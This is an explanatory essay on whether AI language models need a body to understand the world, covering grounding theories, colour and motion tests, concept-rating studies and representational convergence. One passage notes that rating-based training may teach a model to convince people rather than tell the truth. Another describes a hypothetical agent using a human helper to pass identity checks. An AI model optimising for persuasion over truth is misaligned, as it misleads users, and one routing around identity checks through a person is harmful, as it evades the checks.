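Their own reply is that a model can refer to things without having a body. They distinguish five uses of the word "grounding", two of which matter most here. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to sensory and motor representations in the same system, as in Barsalou's theory. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee referential grounding, because something must also make an internal picture of a coconut refer to coconuts.

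Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories in which reference has two main requirements. The first is a causal chain through which the representation carries information about the thing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard of it from others, through a chain that leads back to people who handled it. Text gives a model the same kind of chain. The second requirement is a standard by which the representation can be wrong, which has to come from a history of selection or learning. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there. Training a model to predict the next token sets only a standard for getting text right. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers have people rate a model's answers for truthfulness and train it on the ratings, the model acquires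 the function of saying true things about the world.

One weakness is that raters reward what they believe to be true. They give a convincing falsehood the same score as a fact, so the model may acquire the function of convincing people rather than of telling the truth. This objection applies less to automatic checks in programming, because a program's output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

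Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that models think like people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it does. A child who has picked up the word "uranium" from a cartoon refers to the same metal as a physicist but represents it very differently. Similarly, a model's word "cold" could refer to cold even if its representation had little in common with the tenant's.

### What can anyone know about colour without seeing it?

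Colour is a useful test because touch gives almost no information about it. A blind person can feel that a pineapple is rough and about how big it is, but they depend on other people to tell them that it is yellow, much as a text-only model does.

People born blind know a great deal about how things look. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance, learned from language, agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. A likely reason is that people can infer much about an animal's size and shape from its kind and how it lives, but it's harder to infer that a flamingo is pink. This counts against any version of the strong thesis that requires sight for human-like concepts of visible things. But it doesn't show what would happen without a body, because blind people have one, along with touch, hunger and a lifetime of moving around.

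In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the way language models represented colour words corresponded in structure to CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different colours look to people. CIELAB gives each colour a lightness L, a position a between green and red, and a position b between blue and yellow. In its simplest form, the distance between two colours is

d = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²).

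On a standard screen, pure red is at about (53, 80, 67), a common orange at (75, 24, 79) and pure green at (88, −86, 83). Red is therefore about 61 units from orange and 170 from green. A text-only model can learn some of this structure because people tend to use words for similar colours in similar contexts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light that make up a colour on a screen, and then asked it for the codes of other colour names. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it already represented roughly how the colours relate to one another, and that the examples showed it how to match those relations to the codes.

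The examples matter because distances alone can't determine which colour is which. If we reverse the sign of *a* for every colour, reds and greens change places but every distance stays the same. A few pairs of names and codes would reveal the swap, but they wouldn't convey what red looks like, because a code is only three numbers. Human colour vision is less symmetrical than this (the strongest yellows are much lighter than the strongest blues, for instance), so fewer swaps would go unnoticed. But even if only one arrangement fitted all the data, it would describe only how colour experiences relate to one another, not the experiences themselves.

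A model could therefore represent colour as people do, in the sense of treating the same colours as similar, without ever having experienced one. Knowing that red resembles orange is different from knowing that flamingos are pink, so the findings on blind people and on models don't show which of them knows more about colour. Ratings of thousands of words across many senses give a broader comparison between people and models.

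### Hunger, fatigue and a figure made of dots

Kadambi and colleagues think research on embodied AI has focused too much on external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, such as a robot arm opening a cabinet. They think it has focused too little on internal embodiment, the continuous tracking of a system's own state, which in animals includes hunger, temperature and fatigue. The team, which includes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and a researcher at Google DeepMind, published its argument in *Neuron* on 1 April 2026, according to McNulty's *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (2026).

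An animal has to keep variables such as blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits or it will die. The argument is that signals about the body therefore differ in kind from sights and sounds, because they indicate how well the animal is doing. They affect what it notices, what it remembers and how it responds to others. If a dinner guest asks where the salt is, a person draws on a sense of where their own hand is, how to hold a salt shaker and what the guest wants. Current models can describe hunger but don't need food, and on this account they have no continuous internal state that plays a role comparable to that of bodily signals.

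On safety, Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, says in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". This seems too strong, because pre-training heavily penalises confident mistakes. But the penalty acts on the model's parameters during training, and nothing equivalent to hunger or tiredness builds up while the model works.

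The authors don't think a biological body is necessary. They suggest giving models simulated energy and temperature, then testing whether they stop to "rest" or look for "food" even when this conflicts with their task. They also cite simulated agents that helped each other only when one agent's internal state affected the other's. If substitutes like these are enough, the strong thesis is false about biological bodies, but it might still hold for systems with nothing at stake.

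Kadambi and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People easily see a person when the dots move, and often in a single frame if the limbs are extended. The researchers showed one such frame to several models. Gemini 2.0 labelled it a constellation. Later versions did much better with the upright figure, but when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had trouble recognising it.

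A single image is only an illustration, but Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*. They used recordings of real movement, 158 of one person and 70 of two people interacting, and asked six models to choose the correct action or intention from three options.

| Test with three options | Average score |
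|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Six models, one moving figure | 38% |
| Six models, two interacting figures | 35% |
| Two human participants, one moving figure | 93% |

The models barely beat guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than guessing when naming the actions of single figures, at 29%. However, the models received only eight consecutive frames of each recording, at 128 by 128 pixels, so some of the gap may be due to how little of the movement they saw. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have followed.

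It is less clear that the lack of a body explains the failures. UCLA Health attributes the human ability to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also says newborns can recognise these figures. Newborns have hardly any such experience, so evolution or movement in the womb would have to account for much of the ability. The benchmark paper suggests training models on moving dots, stick figures and similar material. If a model trained on some of these formats could recognise people in others, the original failure would look more like a gap in the training data than an effect of having no body.

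### What do images add?

Unlike the octopus, a model trained on captioned images gets examples of words together with the appearance of what they name. It can learn from pictures of flamingos that they are pink, and can pick out the red cup in a photograph. Pictures also preserve shapes and layouts that a written description usually leaves out. The model may still not see as people do, and vision models make some errors that people rarely make.

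Much of what people learn about objects never appears in a picture. A full suitcase and an empty one can look identical, but lifting them reveals the difference. Text may state the weight, and a video may show someone straining, but neither gives the model the experience of planning a lift, finding the case heavier than expected and correcting its grip. Kadambi and colleagues describe how the brain predicts what a movement will feel like, because waiting for feedback would be too slow, and then uses the difference between prediction and sensation to adjust the movement. Robots can have some of this experience. The benchmark paper mentions a system that combined GPT-4 with vision and force sensors to make coffee, though it still relied on prepared knowledge and hand-written control routines.

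Richer recordings might fill the gap. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything millions of people sense and every movement they make, from birth. A network is then trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. This network would connect "heavy" with the feel of a strained arm far better than any text model could. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect it to know more about the world's structure, but consider this a difference of degree, since text also carries traces of what people have sensed and done. If they are right, adding images, sound and touch should make models gradually more human-like, with no point at which a body becomes indispensable.

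The network would still be learning from other people's actions. It could see what happened when someone pulled a door, but it couldn't push the door to find out whether that worked too. Children seem to need some kind of exchange to learn language. Bender and Koller cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person speaking to them but not from television or radio. Models can plainly learn language without any exchange, so these findings suggest that they learn it in a different way, but aren't evidence of a limit on what they can learn.

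### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that action matters but argue that it needn't be physical. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent meaning by tying them to something outside the symbols. Intelligence, for them, consists of four abilities, and they ask what each one requires:

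- Motivation requires grounding, because a system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state of the world to another.
- Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, as language models have shown.
- Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, which a program can do in any environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience requires feedback on which results are good, and chess programs have learned to play far better than people from feedback in a purely digital world.

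Their example is a language model that has to earn money online. It could write and sell software, compare what each product brings in, and put more effort into whatever works best. They treat survival as just another goal, though an unusually long and difficult one. Kadambi and colleagues take the opposite view, that signals from the body are a different kind of information.

The list shows that a body isn't part of intelligence as Ma and Narayanan define it, and their argument depends mostly on that definition. They leave out emotion, consciousness and the ability to set new goals because they consider these human properties. Their imagined agent also has a human helper who transfers money and passes identity checks, so it can rely on another person's body when it needs one, but all the ideas must come from the agent.

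Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that an agent can be intelligent without that intuition. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the weak thesis. Such an agent might price every job correctly for a removals company, even if its idea of a heavy suitcase differed considerably from that of the people who carry it.

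## Do the models' concepts match human concepts?

People can rate how strongly they experience the concept "suitcase" through their hands, eyes or torso. Psychologists have collected ratings like these for tens of thousands of words, and researchers now compare them with ratings from models. Close agreement would suggest that text and images are enough to learn human-like concepts. If models and people differed mainly in the ratings for hands and torso, that would fit the weak thesis that having a body shapes concepts.

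### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how good or bad something is, how exciting it is and how easily they can picture it. Xu and colleagues call the seven features they used non-sensorimotor because raters weren't asked about a particular sense or part of the body, though they accept that a feature like excitement may still involve the body. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience words through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sense of feelings inside the body such as hunger. The two sets share 4,442 words.

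The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which date from 2023 and are now several generations old. At first the models responded to the Lancaster questions that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word instead. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and people put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for how good or bad something is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

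People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues measured, for each feature, how well one person's ratings agreed with another's and how well a model's ratings agreed with a person's. They then counted the cases where they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
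| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement falls from the first row to the last, and GPT-4 accounts for every success in the lower two rows.

This benchmark is easier to meet than it sounds. If two people's ratings correlate at r, and each person departs from the average opinion in their own way, a rater who always gave the average opinion would correlate with each person at √r. For example, if people correlate with each other at 0.36, this rater would correlate with each of them at 0.6. A model that has learned from the opinions of millions of writers might therefore outscore a typical person without sharing any particular person's concepts. GPT-4 did agree with individuals better than they agreed with each other on six of the seven non-sensorimotor features. Failing the benchmark is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has missed something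 most people share.

Xu and colleagues also compared whole sets of ratings, because people may rate "pasta" and "roses" similarly for smell but still consider pasta much more like noodles. In this comparison, the two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the senses as on non-sensorimotor features, but much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement.

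The researchers suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about how actions feel, or learning concepts of movement may require having moved. Better text could fill the gap in the first case, but the second would require something closer to a body.

### "Justice" in two tasks

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The human ceiling, meaning the agreement expected between two panels of people, is given as about 0.89 in the main text but about 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure would leave the best models almost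 no room to improve.

The leading models now do well on the sensory dimensions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all scored above 0.84, although the words and questions were different from those Xu and colleagues used. The models remain weak on movement. On this set's only movement question, which is about moving oneself, GPT-5.4 scored 0.43, Claude Opus 4.6 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12. However, Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model, scored 0.69. None of these models has a body, so that can't explain why the larger ones did worse. Gemma's score also suggests that existing training data contain a good deal of what people know about which words involve movement.

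The other two experiments used abstract words and named no dimensions. In the first, the researchers asked the model to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: things people sense or do, social situations, emotions and other internal states, and verbal associations. For each category, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. In the second experiment, the model gave five clues that a partner would use to guess the word.

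| Task | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Rating nouns on named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 (0.78 in the appendix) |
| Listing associations of abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Giving clues to abstract words | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The models listed more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. Larger models were no better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.26 on the listing task, while Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 0.37, close to the top. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

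The word "justice" helps explain why models can do well on one task and badly on the other. The rating task asks how strongly "justice" relates to human emotion. The question already mentions emotion, so the model only has to judge how strong the connection is. Many texts describe people who are furious about unfair verdicts, which makes it easy to arrive at a high rating. The listing task supplies only the word. To use invented answers, a person might remember a school bully getting caught and write "relief", while a model might write "law, court, fairness, equality", words that often appear near "justice" in print. The model may know as well as the person does that justice stirs emotion, but this knowledge doesn't affect its list unless something prompts it.

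Chlapanis and colleagues found evidence inside two Gemma models that supports this explanation. Using sparse autoencoders, they identified features whose activity correlated with human ratings on most dimensions, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. When they strengthened a feature for internal states in the smaller model, the share of answers in that category rose by 9.4 percentage points. So the model represents the information in a form that can affect its lists, but normally uses it less than people do.

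The cause is less clear. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to training models to predict text, which rewards learning which words occur together. Post-training is another possible cause, since developers teach assistants to give clear, general answers, and a user who asks about justice rarely wants an example such as a school bully. Comparing these models with versions that had only pre-training would help separate the two explanations.

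The gap is also smaller than 0.36 against 0.91 suggests. The human ceiling compares two panels of about 30 people, and averaging over a panel removes most individual quirks. If panels of n people agree at R, then the agreement r between two individuals follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which Chlapanis and colleagues also use:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With R = 0.91 and n = 30, r is about 0.25, so one person's clues would correlate with the panel's average at about √(0.25 × 0.91), or 0.48. The best model's correlation is lower, even though averaging its answers over ten runs should have raised it. But the model's clues are only somewhat less typical than one person's would be, which is a much less dramatic result.

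The gap between models and humans is also large for concrete words, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe it as specific to abstract ones. Models gave better clues to concrete words than to abstract ones, but their best score on concrete words was 0.53, against a human ceiling above 0.9.

### Which is the odd one out?

The odd-one-out task shows how people think about objects without asking them to rate features. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced a large collection of such choices, explains that the third object affects which similarities matter. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with wine instead, because both are drinks. Over many choices, each object appears in many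 contexts.

Researchers turn the choices into a map by giving every object a score on each of several dimensions. To get the similarity of two objects, they multiply the objects' scores on each dimension and add up the results. Suppose tomato has 2 for food and 0 for drink, milk has 1 and 2, wine has 1 and 3, and table has 0 for both. Tomato and milk then have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to table, so table is the odd one out. If wine replaces table, tomato becomes the odd one out, because milk and wine have a similarity of 7. A program adjusts the scores until they predict as many of the real choices as possible. Researchers don't set the dimensions' meanings in advance, but name each dimension afterwards by looking at which objects score highly on it.

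Researchers derived 66 dimensions from 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives "red", "round" and "animal-related" as examples. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected the same number of choices from language models and from multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The models' choices also produced 66 dimensions that people could make sense of. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's than the language models' choices were. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

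The task never mentions food, animals or colour, so the models had to find their own basis for comparison, and they often chose one that people also use. But the objects were concrete and easy to name, and many of the choices can be made using broad categories such as animals and tools. People disagree about the rest. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of individual human choices, while guessing would match 33%.

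Concepts that people really use should also look much the same from one task to another. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared lists of features, choices among three items and direct ratings of pairs. All three methods gave much the same map of how people relate the items, but the maps for the models of the time varied with the method. GPT-3's choices among three items accounted for 80% of the variation in the distances between items on the human map, yet one model's ratings of pairs failed to separate living things from non-living ones. The difference between rating and listing in the newer models looks like a milder form of the same problem. A good match on one task is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat the same concept in another.

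### Do images make concepts more human?

Xu and colleagues found signs that the models' concepts match human concepts. They assumed that GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images and that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had not. If training on images matters, GPT-4 and Gemini should have the largest advantage on features closely tied to sight. In the human ratings, how easily people can picture something correlates with sight at 0.69, while taste barely correlates with sight. These correlations explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

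Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome this approach as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. It would work best with two models that differed only in whether they were trained on images. But GPT-4 was also newer and generally stronger than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to rule out other causes for the difference in their results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report that the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4.

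Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They collected 35,000 choices about 128 objects from each of 77 openly available models, using a version of the odd-one-out task in which the model picks which of two objects is more like a third. They measured how closely each model's map fitted the human one. Neither pre-training on images nor the number of parameters made much difference. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that trains a model to follow requests, was among the strongest predictors of a human-like map. This may partly reflect the method, because a model without such tuning often answers questions badly regardless of how well it represents the objects.

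In the ratings from Chlapanis and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, which learned only from text, scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model that handles images, scored 0.30. This shows that a model can learn to rate sensory words well without images. It doesn't show that images do harm, because the two models also differ in other ways. Images may still help models learn details that writers rarely mention, such as the exact shape of an unusual tool, but ratings of whole words would barely reflect that knowledge.

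### Training on ratings and prompts to imagine

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words across all 11 dimensions, then tested it on 1,572 other words. The similarities between words in the model's ratings correlated with those in the human ratings at 0.19 before fine-tuning and 0.72 afterwards.

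The improvement carried over between languages. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58, and fine-tuning on English ratings raised the score for Dutch words from 0.13 to 0.64. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's ratings of movement. This makes it unlikely that the model merely memorised a score for each word. It probably already had much of the relevant information and learned to express it as numbers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with the human ones. It seems unlikely that the model lacked information about which words refer to visible things, since it can describe photographs.

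But the method has a clear limit, because practice with one format did little for another, even though both concerned the senses. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 800 multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. This hardly improved its ratings, and on five of the 11 dimensions they were no better than before. Fine-tuning on ratings may therefore make a model much better at rating without changing how it plans a task that involves lifting something. However good its ratings become, the model has learned them from people's reports.

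Prompting takes less computation than changing a model's parameters. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds, and told them to imagine seeing or hearing what was described. The researchers checked whether each caption had the same nearest neighbours inside the language model as the corresponding picture had inside a model trained only on images. They made the same comparison for sounds, using a sound model. Telling the language model to "see" made its neighbours match the image model's more closely and the sound model's less closely. Telling it to "hear" had the opposite effect.

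One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a dish of fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without the instruction to see, the model wrote about the dish's origin, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka. With the instruction, it wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours included spaghetti and filled pancakes.

The effect depended on the model writing such a description. Putting "see" in the prompt without letting the model continue didn't increase the match. Removing the sensory words from what it wrote reduced the match, as did adding random visual words to the captions. In a separate test, telling a model to imagine the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1% on questions about pictures for which it had only captions.

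These results fit the explanation of "justice" well, since a cue in the prompt brings out knowledge that otherwise goes unused. But Wang and colleagues compared the language models with image and sound models, not with people, so the study doesn't show that the instruction makes a model's concepts more human. Someone could test this by adding "imagine being there" to the listing task and checking whether the answers about justice became more emotional.

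### What can a rating show?

Many of the human ratings are available online, so models may have been trained on them. Xu and colleagues checked their results against other sets of human ratings, but those are public too. Their models did worse on the Lancaster Norms than on the Glasgow Norms, which counts against simple copying, because a model that had memorised the published scores should have done equally well on both. Copying is harder to rule out for the newest models, which score well on sensory ratings that have been public since 2017.

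Older systems provide evidence that a model can predict human ratings without having copied them. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, used three ways of representing words as lists of numbers, all older than the Lancaster Norms. They trained a small program to predict the Lancaster ratings from these numbers and tested it on words it hadn't seen. Its average squared error was about two fifths lower than always guessing the mean rating would give. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected new ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and found that simple predictions from language correlated with them at 0.62 on average.

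For taste and smell, Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors, but Chen and colleagues found some of the weakest correlations. This is probably because most words have almost nothing to do with taste. A program that rates every word near zero will rarely be far off, but it may still rank "kitchen" and "holiday" in the wrong order. Both studies show that ordinary text contains a lot of information about the senses, but not that a chatbot uses this information when it gives a rating.

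Even a rating that the model worked out for itself may only report what people think, which is what the reworded question from Xu and colleagues asks for. Someone born without a sense of smell could give "coffee" the highest score for smell because everyone talks about its smell, and match other people's ratings perfectly. Their rating would help us predict what they say about coffee, but not how they act in a kitchen, where they wouldn't notice the smell of burning toast.

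Better tests would use tasks that depend on a feature the prompt doesn't name. For example, a model could plan a house move for a customer with a bad back, using a list that gives each box's contents but not its weight. If the model assigned the pillows to the customer and the books to someone else, its knowledge of weight would be affecting its decisions as well as its ratings.

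## Do models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike?

A model that has read people's ratings can reproduce them without having formed the same concepts on its own. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text came to treat the same things as similar, that would be stronger evidence of shared concepts, because neither could have copied the other. Their data would have at least one thing in common, since the photographs and the text are about the same world.

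### One world, seen through pictures or text

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) first proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner might work out the same objects from either.

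Their mathematical argument starts from how often things occur together. Suppose a camera and a reporter record the same 1,000 scenes, and the reporter names everything in view. Cups appear in 100 scenes, saucers in 50, and both together in 40. If cups and saucers were unrelated, they would appear together in only about 5. Pointwise mutual information measures this surplus:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

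For cups and saucers it is log 8, or about 2.1, whether we count from the photographs or the reports. Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world, certain networks that learn which things occur together develop internal similarities equal to this quantity plus a constant. A network trained on the photographs and one trained on the reports would therefore have the same table of similarities.

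The proof requires each record to preserve everything about the scene, but real captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues concede that language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech. But they found roughly the predicted match for colour. Arranging colours by which ones occur together in photographs gives much the same human-like layout that language models learn from text.

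They also give three reasons to expect convergence in real networks. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The first reason resembles Viteri's argument that only a few kinds of mind work well. This kind of argument is more convincing for representation than for method, since Ana and Ben both think of cards in terms of suits and ranks but sort them differently.

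### Summaries that many minds would use

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had already proposed something similar in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He hypothesised, first, that what matters about a system from far away can usually be summarised in much less than a full description. To predict when a bath will be cool enough to get into, we need the water's temperature and volume, but not the position of every molecule. According to Wentworth, such summaries are what people typically have concepts for. Second, he hypothesised that many different kinds of mind will learn to use approximately the same summaries. In a short outline of the idea, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

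If either hypothesis is true, models are likely to develop human-like concepts. Wentworth's implies this directly, because under it human concepts are the summaries that other minds will also find. The Platonic hypothesis is about artificial networks, so it extends to people only if the brain is under similar pressures. Huh and colleagues think it is, since brains also have to extract the structure in images, text and sounds.

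One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice also depends on complicated human social instincts that come from our particular evolutionary history. Wentworth replied that a mind's needs affect which abstractions it uses, so islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he thinks the available abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples.

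This reply works better for small mismatches than for the concept of justice. A mind without our social instincts might never need our abstraction, and might settle on a similar but different one. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars as they sail. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, although both groups had human brains and the same ocean to navigate. So even concepts about physical matters, like the position of a boat, can depend on someone's tools and training.

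*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical summary of this research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Comparisons between neural networks mainly test the first of these.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare an image model with a language model, researchers need pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k other pictures that the image model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then check how many items are on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for item i is

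sᵢ = (number of items on both lists) / k

and the overall score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared an image model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLlama, on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The score measures how much each picture's nearest neighbours in DINOv2 overlap with its caption's nearest neighbours in OpenLlama. With ten neighbours on each list (k = 10), the score was 0.135, meaning that the two lists shared 1.35 neighbours on average. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, because each of the ten on one list has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other. The models therefore agreed about 14 times as often as chance would predict, but disagreed on more than eight neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues had reached 0.16 in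 similar comparisons, and left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in a much larger collection.

| Neighbours counted (k) | Score among 1,024 items | Score among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

In the larger collection, the lists of ten shared only 0.08 items on average. This is still far above chance, which would give less than 0.00001, and a larger collection is a stricter test. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a sports car may be whatever other vehicle is there, so both models pick it. Among millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and these are both good matches but different items.

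When the researchers let the lists grow with the collection, always including the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed about the same. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored much higher on the larger collections, between 0.35 and 0.62, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

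A second test found a less sharp contrast. It compared how models ranked all pairs of items by similarity, using photographs from 1,000 categories and descriptions of about 500 words. Agreement between image and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between two image models, but 77–85% within single categories. Image and language models therefore seem to share a fair amount of detail, though less than two image models do. Descriptions longer than 100 to 250 words barely increased the agreement, so missing information in the descriptions can't explain the whole gap.

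### How much of the agreement is an artefact?

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence was that more capable language models agreed better with image models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways model size alone can produce such a trend.

Greater width and depth can both make unrelated networks look more similar by chance. Width is the number of values in each internal pattern. With many values and few items, two unrelated networks will show some accidental similarity, and for many common measures it grows roughly as the width divided by the number of items. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, whereas two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so a close match by chance is more likely.

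To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. With a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

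This correction removed most of the trend in measures that compare the arrangement of all items. For one such measure, linear CKA, the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

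Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so the agreement that survived is also coarse. They are right about what the score measures at that size. The two studies are fairly consistent, since both find real agreement about which things broadly belong together and much less about their exact arrangement. Landau and Keren point out that such evidence is compatible with a weaker conclusion than the Platonic one, namely that models trained on large datasets may develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself.

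### Better captions and better comparisons

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off for recent language models when they measured capability by reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suggest that this was partly because the Wikipedia captions are short and noisy. With detailed descriptions written by people, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a broad knowledge test and their agreement with an image model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after a model shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The trend therefore seems to depend more on the content of a caption than on its length.

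The language models' agreement with image models did not correlate significantly with their performance on mathematical word problems. This makes sense if the agreement comes from knowledge about the kinds of things that appear in pictures. Either way, we can't infer much from closer agreement about how well a language model reasons in mathematics, let alone whether it reasons as people do.

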